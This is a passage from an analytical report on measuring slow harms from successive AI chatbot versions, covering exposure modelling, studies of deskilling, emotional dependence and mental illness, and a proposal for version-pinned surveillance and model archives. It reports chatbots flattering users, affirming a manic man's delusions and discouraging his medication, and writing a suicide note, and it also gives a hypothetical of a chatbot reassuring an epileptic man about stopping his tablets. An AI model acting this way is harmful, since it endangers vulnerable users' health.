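| Version | Months used | Hours a month | Total hours | Calculation | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
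| A | 1–5 | 10 | 50 | (2 × 10 × 0.5) + (3 × 10 × 0.25) | 17.5 |
| B | 6–9 | 20 | 80 | (3 × 20 × 1) + (1 × 20 × 0.5) | 70 |
| C | 10–12 | 40 | 120 | 3 × 40 × 0 | 0 |

The user would naturally name C in a report, and C accounts for nearly half of the hours. But under these weights, C accounts for none of the relevant exposure, and B accounts for 80%.

The usual model then links exposure to risk:

risk = baseline risk × e^(β × WCE)

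If β is 0.01, the user's 87.5 weighted hours multiply the risk by 2.4. This assumes that an hour does the same damage on every version. To drop that assumption, the analyst can give each version its own β, so the exponent becomes 17.5β_A + 70β_B + 0β_C. With a new version every two months, there would soon be too many βs to estimate separately, so the analyst would need partial pooling.

Nobody knows the right weights for AI harms. Drug researchers can choose weights based on what they know about a drug, or estimate them by fitting a flexible curve to the data. *The weighted cumulative exposure method and its application to pharmacoepidemiology* (Kelly, Salter and Pratt, 2023) reviewed 19 drug studies that used this method. Eleven of them compared a fitted curve with simpler measures of exposure, and in ten of those the curve fit the data better.

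The curves differ a lot between drugs. For flurazepam, a sleeping pill, doses taken more than 10 days earlier had no effect on the risk of a fall. For steroids taken for arthritis, doses from two and a half years earlier were still associated with infections. A chatbot's effect on sleep might follow a curve like flurazepam's, and its effect on skill might follow one like the steroids', but that is a guess.

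The method also has practical limits. Kelly and colleagues note that the standard software handles one exposure at a time and does not account for people switching drugs. This is a problem for chatbots, whose users switch versions every few months. The fitted curve is also unstable when the effect is weak.

### When everyone moves on the same day

Even with perfect records, researchers cannot separate the effects of causes that always change together. Suppose a provider moves all its users from version A to version B on 1 March, and the harm rate rises. Version B may be the cause, but so may anything else that changed at about that time, such as the school term, a news story or a safety filter. Collecting data on more users does not help, because they all changed versions on the same date. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

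Slow harms make it worse, because the analyst also has to consider how long each person has been using AI. The calendar date is always the date of first use plus the time since then. Suppose the risk changes steadily with all three:

risk = a × date + b × time since first use + c × date of first use

Replacing the date with the sum of the other two gives

risk = (a + b) × time since first use + (a + c) × date of first use

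Suppose a user's risk changes by a each month because of new versions, by b with each month of use, and by c for each month later that the user adopted the product. Researchers can estimate a + b and a + c from the data, but not a, b and c separately. If a user's risk rises by 3 units a month, the versions may be getting worse by 3 units a month, the harm may be building up by 3, or the two may add up to 3 in some other combination. Assuming that early and late adopters are alike (c = 0) would allow researchers to estimate a and b separately, but the two groups probably differ in age, work and interest in technology.

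The provider can solve much of this by moving users to new versions at different times. In the invented example below, it randomly divides users into three groups. The figures are new cases per 10,000 users in each quarter, with the version in brackets.

| Group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to B in quarter 2 | 10 (A) | 14 (B) | 19 (B) |
| Moves to B in quarter 3 | 10 (A) | 13 (A) | 16 (B) |
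| Keeps A | 10 (A) | 13 (A) | 15 (A) |

The bottom row shows that the rate would have reached 15 on A. If everyone had moved to B in quarter 2, the analyst would have seen only the top row and might have blamed B for the whole rise from 10 to 19. B adds 1 case in a user's first quarter and 4 in the second, the pattern of a harm that builds up. Because the groups are random, they contain the same mix of new and long-standing users.

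Staggered migration lets the provider measure B's effect even if no group stays on A. In quarter 2, the first group has 1 more case than the second, and in quarter 3, when both use B, it has 3 more. These differences add up to the same total effect of 4, provided that a first quarter on B causes the same harm whenever it occurs. Once the last group has moved, however, the provider cannot measure effects that take longer to appear unless it keeps a holdback group on the old version.

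Some of the rise from 10 to 15 among people who kept A may be caused by A, and only a comparison with people who use no AI could show that. Users who chose when to switch, such as the subscribers who kept GPT-4o until February 2026, would not make a fair comparison group.

### Cigarettes and mobile phones

Researchers have studied two other products that people used for decades while manufacturers kept changing them.

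Filtered cigarettes grew from almost nothing to about half of US sales during the 1950s. "Light" brands followed, with tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke when a machine measured the tar. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or inhaled harder, and took in much more tar than the rating suggested. The American Cancer Society's second Cancer Prevention Study asked about 940,000 adults in 1982 which brand they smoked, if any, and counted lung cancer deaths over the next six years. The death rate was about the same for smokers of very-low-tar, low-tar and medium-tar filtered brands, and higher for smokers of unfiltered high-tar brands.

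That analysis used the brand each participant smoked in 1982 to represent decades of smoking. Many participants had switched brands, some probably because they already felt ill. The other common measure, pack-years (packs per day multiplied by years of smoking), covers the whole smoking history but treats all cigarettes as the same.

Comparing generations of cigarettes did not show whether newer designs were safer. In the early 1960s, American women who smoked were about 3 times as likely to die of lung cancer as women who had never smoked. The ratio rose to about 13 in the 1980s and about 26 in the 2000s. Cigarettes changed over those decades, but women also started younger and smoked for longer, so design, date and time since first use all changed together.

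Mobile phone researchers faced the same difficulty with successive network generations. The Interphone study, which the cancer agency IARC coordinated from 1999, compared people with and without brain tumours in 13 countries. According to *Emerging aspects of mobile phone use*, none of Interphone's early publications linked tumours to less than ten years of use. The Swedish and German studies found higher risks after ten years of use, though for different tumours, and the other national studies did not.

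Most studies of this kind asked people to recall their phone use, including how long they talked, how many years they had owned a phone and which side of the head they held it to. *Validation of exposure assessment and assessment of recruitment methods* describes the accuracy of such estimates as poor. People with a tumour may also try harder to remember than healthy people.

A case-control study summarised in *The Controversy about a Possible Relationship between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer* separated phone types. The odds ratio, which approximates the relative risk for a rare disease, was 1.6 for analogue phones (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3) and 0.9 for digital ones (0.5 to 1.5). But analogue phones came first, and their owners had used them for about two and a half years, compared with one year for digital phones. The difference in odds ratios could come from the type of phone or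 from the length of use.

The COSMOS cohort tried to avoid the memory problem by recruiting phone users first and then following them. *Long-term effect of mobile phone use on sleep quality* reports that participants in Sweden and Finland agreed to let researchers see their operators' records. In Sweden, 50,736 of the more than 250,000 people invited joined, and in Finland, 13,070 of more than 160,000 did. Recruitment across the six countries ran from 2007 to 2019, according to *Use of Mobile Phones and Radiofrequency-Emitting Devices in the COSMOS-France Cohort*, so people joined during different phone generations.

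| Study | What counted as exposure | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer Prevention Study II | Tar rating of the brand smoked in 1982 | Other brands, and how people actually smoked |
| Interphone | Remembered phone use | Accuracy, and much of the difference between phone generations |
| Danish subscriber cohort | Having a phone subscription | How much each person called |
| COSMOS | Operators' records of calls | People who declined, and how strongly each phone transmitted |

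The description of the Danish cohort comes from *Ecological Analysis of Spatiotemporal Patterns in Brain Tumor Incidence*. Even exact call records measure dose imperfectly, because third-generation phones transmit at much lower power than second-generation ones.

National statistics can provide a rough check without exposure records. US rates of most brain tumours were stable from 2000 to 2021 while phone subscriptions grew to 361 million, according to *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use*, so it is unlikely that any generation of phones had a large effect. The same check would be much weaker for AI and depression, because depression has many other causes that change from year to year.

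Tar and transmitted power at least put different products on one scale, and researchers can try the same with AI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to rate how strongly 100 models from 2023 to 2025 seek a relationship with the user, on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. An analyst could multiply each month's hours by the score of the version in use, and would then need one β instead of one for each version. But the scores may not reflect users' actual exposure, because months of conversation with a chatbot may not resemble 100 test prompts, just as smokers did not smoke like the machine used to measure tar.

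### Loss of skill

There is good evidence that people can perform worse without AI immediately after using it. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got grades 48% higher than the control group's in practice, but 17% lower in an exam without the tutor. In another experiment, 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those with AI help scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others.

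These experiments mostly show that people failed to learn something, not that they lost a skill they had. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says the results do not establish durable skill loss and notes that a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided the harm.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI software for spotting polyps in late 2021. The study, summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it.

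An expert quoted by Science Media Centre (2025) pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382 when the AI was introduced, so doctors may have found less because they were busier. This is an example of the identification problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine, and lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations.

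A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI. The share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm was:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
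| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio after AI compared with before was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study it was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The studies measured slightly different outcomes, but a loss of about 20% in the odds would fit both, so the results conflict less than the headlines make it seem.

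All 13 doctors went through the phases in the same order. The inexperienced ones were on average 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and what they learned in that time could hide a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for time, but with 13 doctors the adjustment can only be rough.

### Emotional dependence

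Randomised trials show that a chatbot's design can increase attachment within a month. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 British adults were asked to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to versions of Llama-3.1-70B adjusted to be more or less relationship-seeking.

People with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. This distress grew by an average of about 2 points a week in all groups, with most of the increase in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The friendlier versions' advantage in how engaging people found them shrank from 11 points to 4. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

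OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial with GPT-4o. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 people were asked to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with text or voice and the type of conversation assigned at random. Participants who used it longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But they chose how long to use it, so growing loneliness could have led to more use. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but the trial had no group that used no chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

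In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely and spent more time with other people, and was still less lonely two weeks after returning to AI. The effects were small (0.10 standard deviations at first, if the coefficients are standardised as is usual). Most participants used AI mainly for work, so the harm, if it is one, may not be limited to companion chatbots. The study measured the effect of current AI use regardless of version, so it can't show which versions cause the effect.

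The longest studies last about a year and rely on surveys. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbots with invented personalities, and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who kept up intense use had lower well-being, and less time with other people mostly explained the link. The heaviest users at the start were less likely to take the second survey, and the researchers corrected for this statistically. They had no access to the platform's model updates, so they could not tell whether the chatbots had changed during the year.

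It is also unclear whether chatbot use or distress comes first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, more chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. On a broader measure, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling disconnected. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a study of 3,843 adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse.

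Chatbots can cause attachment, and heavy use often accompanies loneliness, but whether the attachment becomes a lasting disorder is unproven. A review of 12 studies concluded that they do not demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

### Worsening mental illness

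The evidence is weakest for these harms, although the individual cases are the most alarming. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, clinicians describe a minority of users who drift over days or weeks into delusions or a suicidal crisis. Most versions stay in use long enough for a harm that develops over weeks, but not for one that worsens slowly over months.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT affirmed his grandiose beliefs and discouraged him from taking his prescribed antipsychotic. The report is unusually useful for identifying the version involved because it names the model, GPT-4o, and draws on the transcript. But Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and cannot say whether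 the chatbot contributed at all.

Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and found 38 whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That proportion, about 7 in 10,000, is not a harm rate, because nobody knows how many of the patients used chatbots, and doctors do not always ask about it.

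Surveys of the general population have produced conflicting results. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people once and found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A study that followed people over time, described in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*, found no effect. It used survey data from June 2024 to January 2025 to imitate a randomised trial. Frequent users scored 0.18 points lower than other people on a standard 27-point depression scale (95% interval −0.94 to 0.59).

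This makes a large average effect unlikely. But if AI use had worsened the scores of one in 20 frequent users by 10 points, the average would have risen by only 0.5, which is still inside the interval. The researchers also had follow-up data for only 16% of participants.

### Study length and version life

The next table compares the lengths of the main studies with the systems they tested.

| Study | Design | Length | System | Can researchers still use it? |
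|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Randomised, 981 people | 28 days | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | In the API only, until 14 January 2027 |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randomised, 2,028 people in daily use | 4 weeks | Llama-3.1-70B, adjusted | Yes, the model's weights are public |
| Zhao and colleagues | Randomised, 625 people | 14 days, plus 2 weeks of follow-up | Any AI assistant | No single version to return to |
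| Zhang and colleagues | Two surveys, 439 people | 12 months | Character.AI, versions unknown | No known version to return to |
| Polish colonoscopy study | Before and after, 1,443 procedures | 6 months | Olympus's ENDO-AID | Only if clinics still run the same software |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Three phases, 13 doctors | November 2021 to June 2025 | Medtronic's GI Genius, version 2 | Only if clinics still run the same software |

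The four-week trials are shorter than the average gap of 60 days between Claude Opus releases, so they can test a single version, but they are too short to detect a harm that takes six months to develop. The 12-month surveys last long enough for such a harm to develop, but a provider releasing at that pace would bring out about six versions in that time.

Publication takes time as well. Fang and colleagues released their results on 25 March 2025. Thirty days later OpenAI began releasing the flattering update to GPT-4o, and in August it removed the model for most ChatGPT users. For about a month after publication, the results described the chatbot that people were using. Because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, the API version that remains available until January may not be the one that participants talked to.

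Pedersen and colleagues could keep one software version for more than three and a half years because a polyp detector does a narrow job in a few clinics. A chatbot trial of that length would need a model that stayed available as long, and the longest-lived of the ten API models compared earlier will have stayed available for 29 months. Large Claude models last 12 to 14 months, so even a trial in which each person used one for only a year would have to recruit everyone within about two months of release. An open model such as Llama has no such deadline, but far fewer people use a four-year-old open model than the chatbots whose effects researchers want to study.

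## What version-pinned surveillance would require

A year-long trial needs a model that stays available for a year, and an investigator who wants to repeat a harmful conversation needs the system that produced it. Version-pinned surveillance would link every harm report and every unit of exposure to an exact configuration, and keep that configuration available for study. It has six parts, each of which exists somewhere in an early form, but no provider offers all of them.

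| Part | Who would hold it | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed identifier for each configuration | The provider, with a copy of the list at a regulator | Replicate's hashes, for the models it hosts |
| That identifier in every log and harm report | The provider, and developers who build on its API | A model name in API responses, and no version field in most reporting forms |
| Published use of each configuration | The provider | Occasional single figures, such as the 0.1% of users choosing GPT-4o |
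| A dated log of changes to prompts, filters and routers | The provider | Release notes that leave most of these changes out |
| Overlap between old and new versions | The provider | Temporary access to older models for some organisations |
| Access to retired models for investigators | The provider or an independent archive | Claude Opus 3, on request |

### An identifier for the whole configuration

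Replicate's hashes depend on each model version's contents, so any change produces a new hash. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, model authors publish a new version when they retrain the model, fix a bug or update the software it depends on. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other companies they studied, and they take Replicate as proof that fixed identifiers work in live services.

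A chatbot provider could do the same for a whole configuration. It would hash the weights, system prompt, filters, router rules, tools and serving settings separately, then hash the list of six results to get the configuration identifier. Changing one word of the prompt would change the identifier, and comparing the old and new lists would show that only the prompt had changed. Memory differs from user to user, so the identifier should cover the software that selects memories but not the memories themselves.

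Analysts would have to avoid splitting the data too finely. If a provider tried every combination of four prompts, three sets of filters and two routers during a version's six weeks, there would be 24 configurations, and the 12 reports expected in the earlier example would average half a report each. Analysts would need to group configurations that share a part, such as a prompt, which they can do only if the identifier can be matched to the list. OpenAI's system_fingerprint field had no such list, so outsiders could not tell what its changing codes meant.

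Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a similar check for AI agents at banks. A registry would store the hash of each approved system prompt, and software would check the agent's prompt against that hash every time the agent ran. A mismatch would raise an alert and suspend the agent. This might have stopped the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt, if the person making them could not also change the registry. Narayanan and Nagaraj simulated other parts of their framework, with 17 invented agents and no real language model, but the prompt check is only a design.

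Customers would still have to trust the provider's identifier, because only someone with access to the provider's servers, such as an auditor, could recompute the hashes.

### Logs, counts and a change log

The provider would store the version identifier with every answer and attach it to any harm report. Developers would also save it and include it when they report an incident.

To calculate a rate, analysts also need to know how much people used each configuration, and for what. Providers can count this. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But OpenAI published these figures for the whole service, not for each model. Anthropic's API customers can do some of the counting themselves, because they can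 download their own use broken down by model.

The classifier that sorts the conversations needs a version number as well. Suppose 10 in 100,000 users have a condition, and the classifier finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags about 110 people in total. If an update halves the false alarms, it flags about 60, although the same number of users have the condition. OpenAI warns that its measurements may not be comparable over time. The provider could avoid much of this problem by rescoring a stored sample of old conversations, kept with users' consent, whenever it changes the classifier.

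The change log would record every change to a prompt, filter or router, as under the component trigger, and the product it applied to. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety report for that release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), notes that ChatGPT Work and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, kept the July versions. One person could therefore have used two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol on the same day.

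Customised chatbots, which OpenAI calls GPTs, need entries too. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it automatically moved the GPTs that customers had built on it to newer models, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A GPT's name and instructions could stay the same while the underlying weights changed. Publishing such changes in a machine-readable form should be easy, because OpenAI already does this for the shutdown dates of its API models.

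### One complaint from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a man with epilepsy asks a chatbot whether he can stop taking his tablets. The chatbot reassures him, he stops, and he has a seizure. His sister reports the saved conversation seven months later, with his permission. By then the provider has replaced the model three times.

The report contains the identifier for each message. Most of the conversation, including the reassurance, came from configuration C. An analyst looks up all the reports of people stopping medication on a chatbot's advice and divides them by the number of conversations about medication:

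| Configuration | Weights | System prompt | Conversations about medication | Reports | Reports per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 6 | Old | 6 million | 6 | 1.0 |
| B | Version 7 | Old | 5 million | 5 | 1.0 |
| C | Version 7 | New | 4 million | 14 | 3.5 |

C accounts for 27% of the conversations and 14 of the 25 reports. If the three configurations were equally safe, C would get at least 14 reports by chance about 0.2% of the time. B used the same weights and had a normal rate, so the analyst suspects the new prompt. With only the model's name, the analyst would have combined B and C, found 2.1 reports per million, and probably blamed the weights.

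These are rates of reports, which may rise after a news story, so the analyst checks the dates and then runs an experiment. The provider loads the retired weights and restores the old filters, router and settings. With the man's consent, it also restores the details the chatbot had saved about him. An investigator replays the conversation up to the question about the tablets, 200 times each with the new and old prompts. Two doctors read the answers without knowing which prompt produced them, and find 18 dangerous answers with the new prompt and 2 with the old. If the prompts were equally safe, a split this uneven against the new prompt would occur about once in 5,000 times.

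This is equivalent to giving a patient the drug again, without the danger. It also helps current users, because the provider can check whether the present version still has the same instruction in its prompt.

Today the investigation would probably end with the sister's report. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a similar case. When researchers went back to an earlier failure of their own, ten of the fifteen models in the original work had disappeared in two waves a month apart. The researchers could no longer tell whether the model, the provider, a time limit or their own software had caused the failure.

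### What to keep besides the weights

According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company's promise to keep model weights also covers models it uses heavily internally, and lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists. Anthropic also writes a report on each retired model, which includes an interview with the model about its development and use. It archives its analysis of the model's deployment with this report, and that archive would be a natural place for a final count of harm reports and use.

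Anthropic has gone further for one retired model, Claude Opus 3, which it still offers to paying chatbot subscribers and to developers who apply. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* states that the company intends to grant access liberally but makes no similar commitment for later models. OpenAI's deprecation page makes no promise about weights, but it mentions that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through the sales team after a model's shutdown. That arrangement would suit a large company better than an academic investigator.

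Other hosts sometimes keep a model available after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it, and kept one of Cohere's models for 338 days after Cohere retired it. Investigators can use that time, but the host's filters and settings may differ from the original configuration.

Many biomedical papers depend on language models that are soon retired. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) covers 5,242 papers that used one or more of the 50 most common language models. In 42% of the cases where a paper used a model, the provider had already retired it by publication or planned to within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, or just under 18 months.

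Weights alone would not have been enough to repeat the epilepsy conversation. An archive would also need:

- every revision of the system prompt, with dates
- the safety filters and the thresholds at which they act
- the router and its training state, since OpenAI kept retraining the one for GPT-5
- the tokenizer, serving software, numerical precision and sampling settings
- the results that search and other tools returned, because the web will have changed
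- the tests and the grading software behind the provider's safety scores

The provider holds most of this information, but a developer who builds on an API may be the only one with the prompt. OpenAI set a closing date of 30 November 2026 for its reusable-prompt storage service and told developers to move their prompts into their own code.

Even the interface has to stay the same. Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls randomness, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Its models since Claude 4.7 had already rejected any value but the default. An investigator who ran an old test at a temperature of zero could not repeat that test on the new interface. The border-input test for silent updates also depends on that setting.

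An archive must also record how its files depend on one another. *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (2026) makes this point about open models, many of which are modified versions of other models. A file that contains only the modifications is useless unless the model it modifies was also kept.

### Computing capacity, privacy and secrets

Storing the weights is cheap. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Keeping models in service costs far more, and Anthropic says the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

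Models that must answer the public at any moment have to stay loaded, but investigators can wait for a model to load. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian computing cluster for humanities researchers that keeps its popular models loaded and loads the others only on request. Rarely used models therefore occupy hardware only while they run. Reloading takes time because the system has to fetch the weights and restart the serving software. *C2CServe* (2026) and *ModelLess* (2026) propose ways to shorten this delay for commercial services, where customers are waiting.

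Suppose a provider has 30 retired models, each needs one server, and investigators use each for 40 hours a month. Keeping them all loaded would take 30 servers. Loading them on demand would take

30 × 40 × 12 / 8,760 ≈ 1.6 servers

running all year. The provider would also pay engineers to keep old software working on new hardware, and for a company with many models that could easily cost more than the servers.

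Privacy makes it harder to keep the records that surveillance would need. OpenAI removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days and deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI stores nothing. If reports about AI arrived as slowly as those of unlisted drug reactions, the API log would usually be gone before the report came in. Narayanan and Nagaraj want banks to keep a record of everything an agent does, typically for seven years.

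Long storage of conversations has already caused a dispute. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and API content indefinitely as possible evidence in a lawsuit by the New York Times. OpenAI objected in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the order conflicted with its promises to users. The duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, and the modified order excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

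Surveillance can work with much less data than the court wanted. For most purposes, a provider could delete the text after 30 days and keep one row per conversation with the date, the configuration, a coded user number and the general subject. It would keep the full text only when somebody files a report and agrees to let the provider keep it. But a row showing that user 48213 talked about suicide is sensitive even without the text. For those subjects, the provider could keep only totals, or ask permission to keep the rows. Totals are enough to compare versions, but not to match users with hospital records or study a harm that builds up over years.

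Providers will also object that prompts, filters and usage figures are trade secrets. The public does not need to see the contents, so a public entry could read "safety filter changed, 9 March", with the hash. The provider could show the filter itself to a regulator in confidence, which would also avoid showing people how to get around it. A competitor could guess the wording of a short prompt and check the guess against the hash, unless the provider adds a secret random string before hashing. Usage figures are harder, because analysts need fairly exact numbers. A provider might reasonably publish them a month late or in ranges, and give the exact figures to the regulator.

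The remaining drawback affects people who stay on a version known to be worse. The Tech Justice Law Project, a campaign group, criticised OpenAI for profiting from a defective model when it restored GPT-4o for subscribers. The archive avoids this problem because investigators can test a retired model without offering it to the public.

### The case for replacing models quickly

If new models are safer, keeping people on old ones harms them. OpenAI published the best-known evidence for this in October 2025, after updating the model that most ChatGPT users get. Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers to difficult conversations, and compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o:

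| Type of conversation | Answers rated | Fewer undesired answers with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 677 | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% |

OpenAI had 500 million weekly users in early 2025, and 0.15% of them is 750,000 people a week showing signs of suicidal planning. If one in ten of those people got an undesired answer from GPT-4o, a 52% reduction would spare about 39,000 people a week, so each month of delay would mean roughly 170,000 more undesired answers. The one-in-ten rate is an assumption, but the estimate illustrates why a rule that slowed all updates to improve the statistics would be hard to defend.

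Later versions have mostly, but not always, continued the improvement. In November 2025 the fast version of GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than the October model on tests of mental health and emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI then reported gains on both with GPT-5.2. The August 2026 safety report covers six more versions. Software played a distressed user in long conversations, and the scores give the share of the model's messages that met OpenAI's policy:

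| Version | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% | 99.6% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% | 98.1% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% | 98.1% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 91.1% | 97.7% | 96.5% |

On self-harm, the share of messages that broke the policy fell from 18.4% to 3.3% by June. It then tripled to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because it had seen no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model on real users. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI had said of GPT-5.1 that such trials are small and the events rare, so the results have wide error bars.

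The three versions called GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 16.1%, 14.8% and 3.3% of messages. An analyst who treated them as one product would have combined versions whose failure rates on this test differed by as much as nearly fivefold.

### Why the case for speed needs version-level evidence

The October figures may overstate the improvement because OpenAI built its automated tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two versions each fail on 10% of requests, independently of each other. If a developer tests both on the requests that the old version failed, the old one fails every time and the new one 10% of the time. The new version looks ten times safer, although the two are equally safe. This effect probably contributed to the rise in the mental health score reported in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from 27% for the August version of GPT-5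 to 93% for the October one. It could also have favored GPT-5 in the comparison with GPT-4o, if the clinicians' conversations were chosen in the same way.

OpenAI also estimated from real conversations that undesired answers about self-harm had fallen by 65%, and that estimate does not have the same problem. But OpenAI added safeguards and sent sensitive conversations to safer models in the same period, so the drop can't be credited to the new weights alone. The cause makes no difference to users, but it matters to an analyst who wants to know whether retiring GPT-4o protected anyone, since a router could have protected them without a new model.

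OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* claimed that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. An outside test found a difference in the opposite direction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and similar subjects. *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* (Booth, 2025) reported 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5 agreed to write a fictional suicide note and GPT-4o refused, according to Futurism. If the two sets of answers are treated as separate samples, a gap that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

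These results could all be correct. The campaigners used their own prompts and definition of harm, and if they tested GPT-5 before 3 October, they tested a different model from the one the clinicians rated. A configuration identifier on each result would show which model was tested.

The improvement was also uneven. Between August and October, GPT-5's rate of invented answers on a test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. That small increase is worth accepting for much better crisis responses, but it means that whether the model became safer depends on which harm is considered.

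OpenAI could compare the August and October versions only because it still had the August one. The mental health tests did not exist when it released the August version, so it ran them on that version later. A provider that wants to show that fast replacement protects people needs archived versions as much as its critics do.

On the evidence so far, replacing a model probably protects users from the failures that providers measure and train against. Its effect on harms that nobody measures, such as slow dependence, is much less clear. The sensible response is to let most users switch quickly while keeping the old version available for testing, and perhaps in use by a small group.

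### Three designs

Full pinning would apply all six parts to every product and keep each old version available to any customer for a year. API providers already pay much of the cost of serving old models, since the API versions compared earlier lasted at least 12 months. The added cost would be higher for chatbots, because GPT-5.1 lasted only four months in ChatGPT. Users would also choose their own versions, so people attached to an old model would stay on it, and analysts could not compare them fairly with everyone else.

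A cheaper design would pin versions only for high-risk uses, such as hospital software, where many customers already avoid frequent changes. If the earlier tool with 50,000 professional users were pinned for a year instead of six weeks, it would have 5 expected events instead of 0.6, and the smallest detectable relative risk would fall from about 7 to about 2.3. But the rules would not cover most consumer chatbots.

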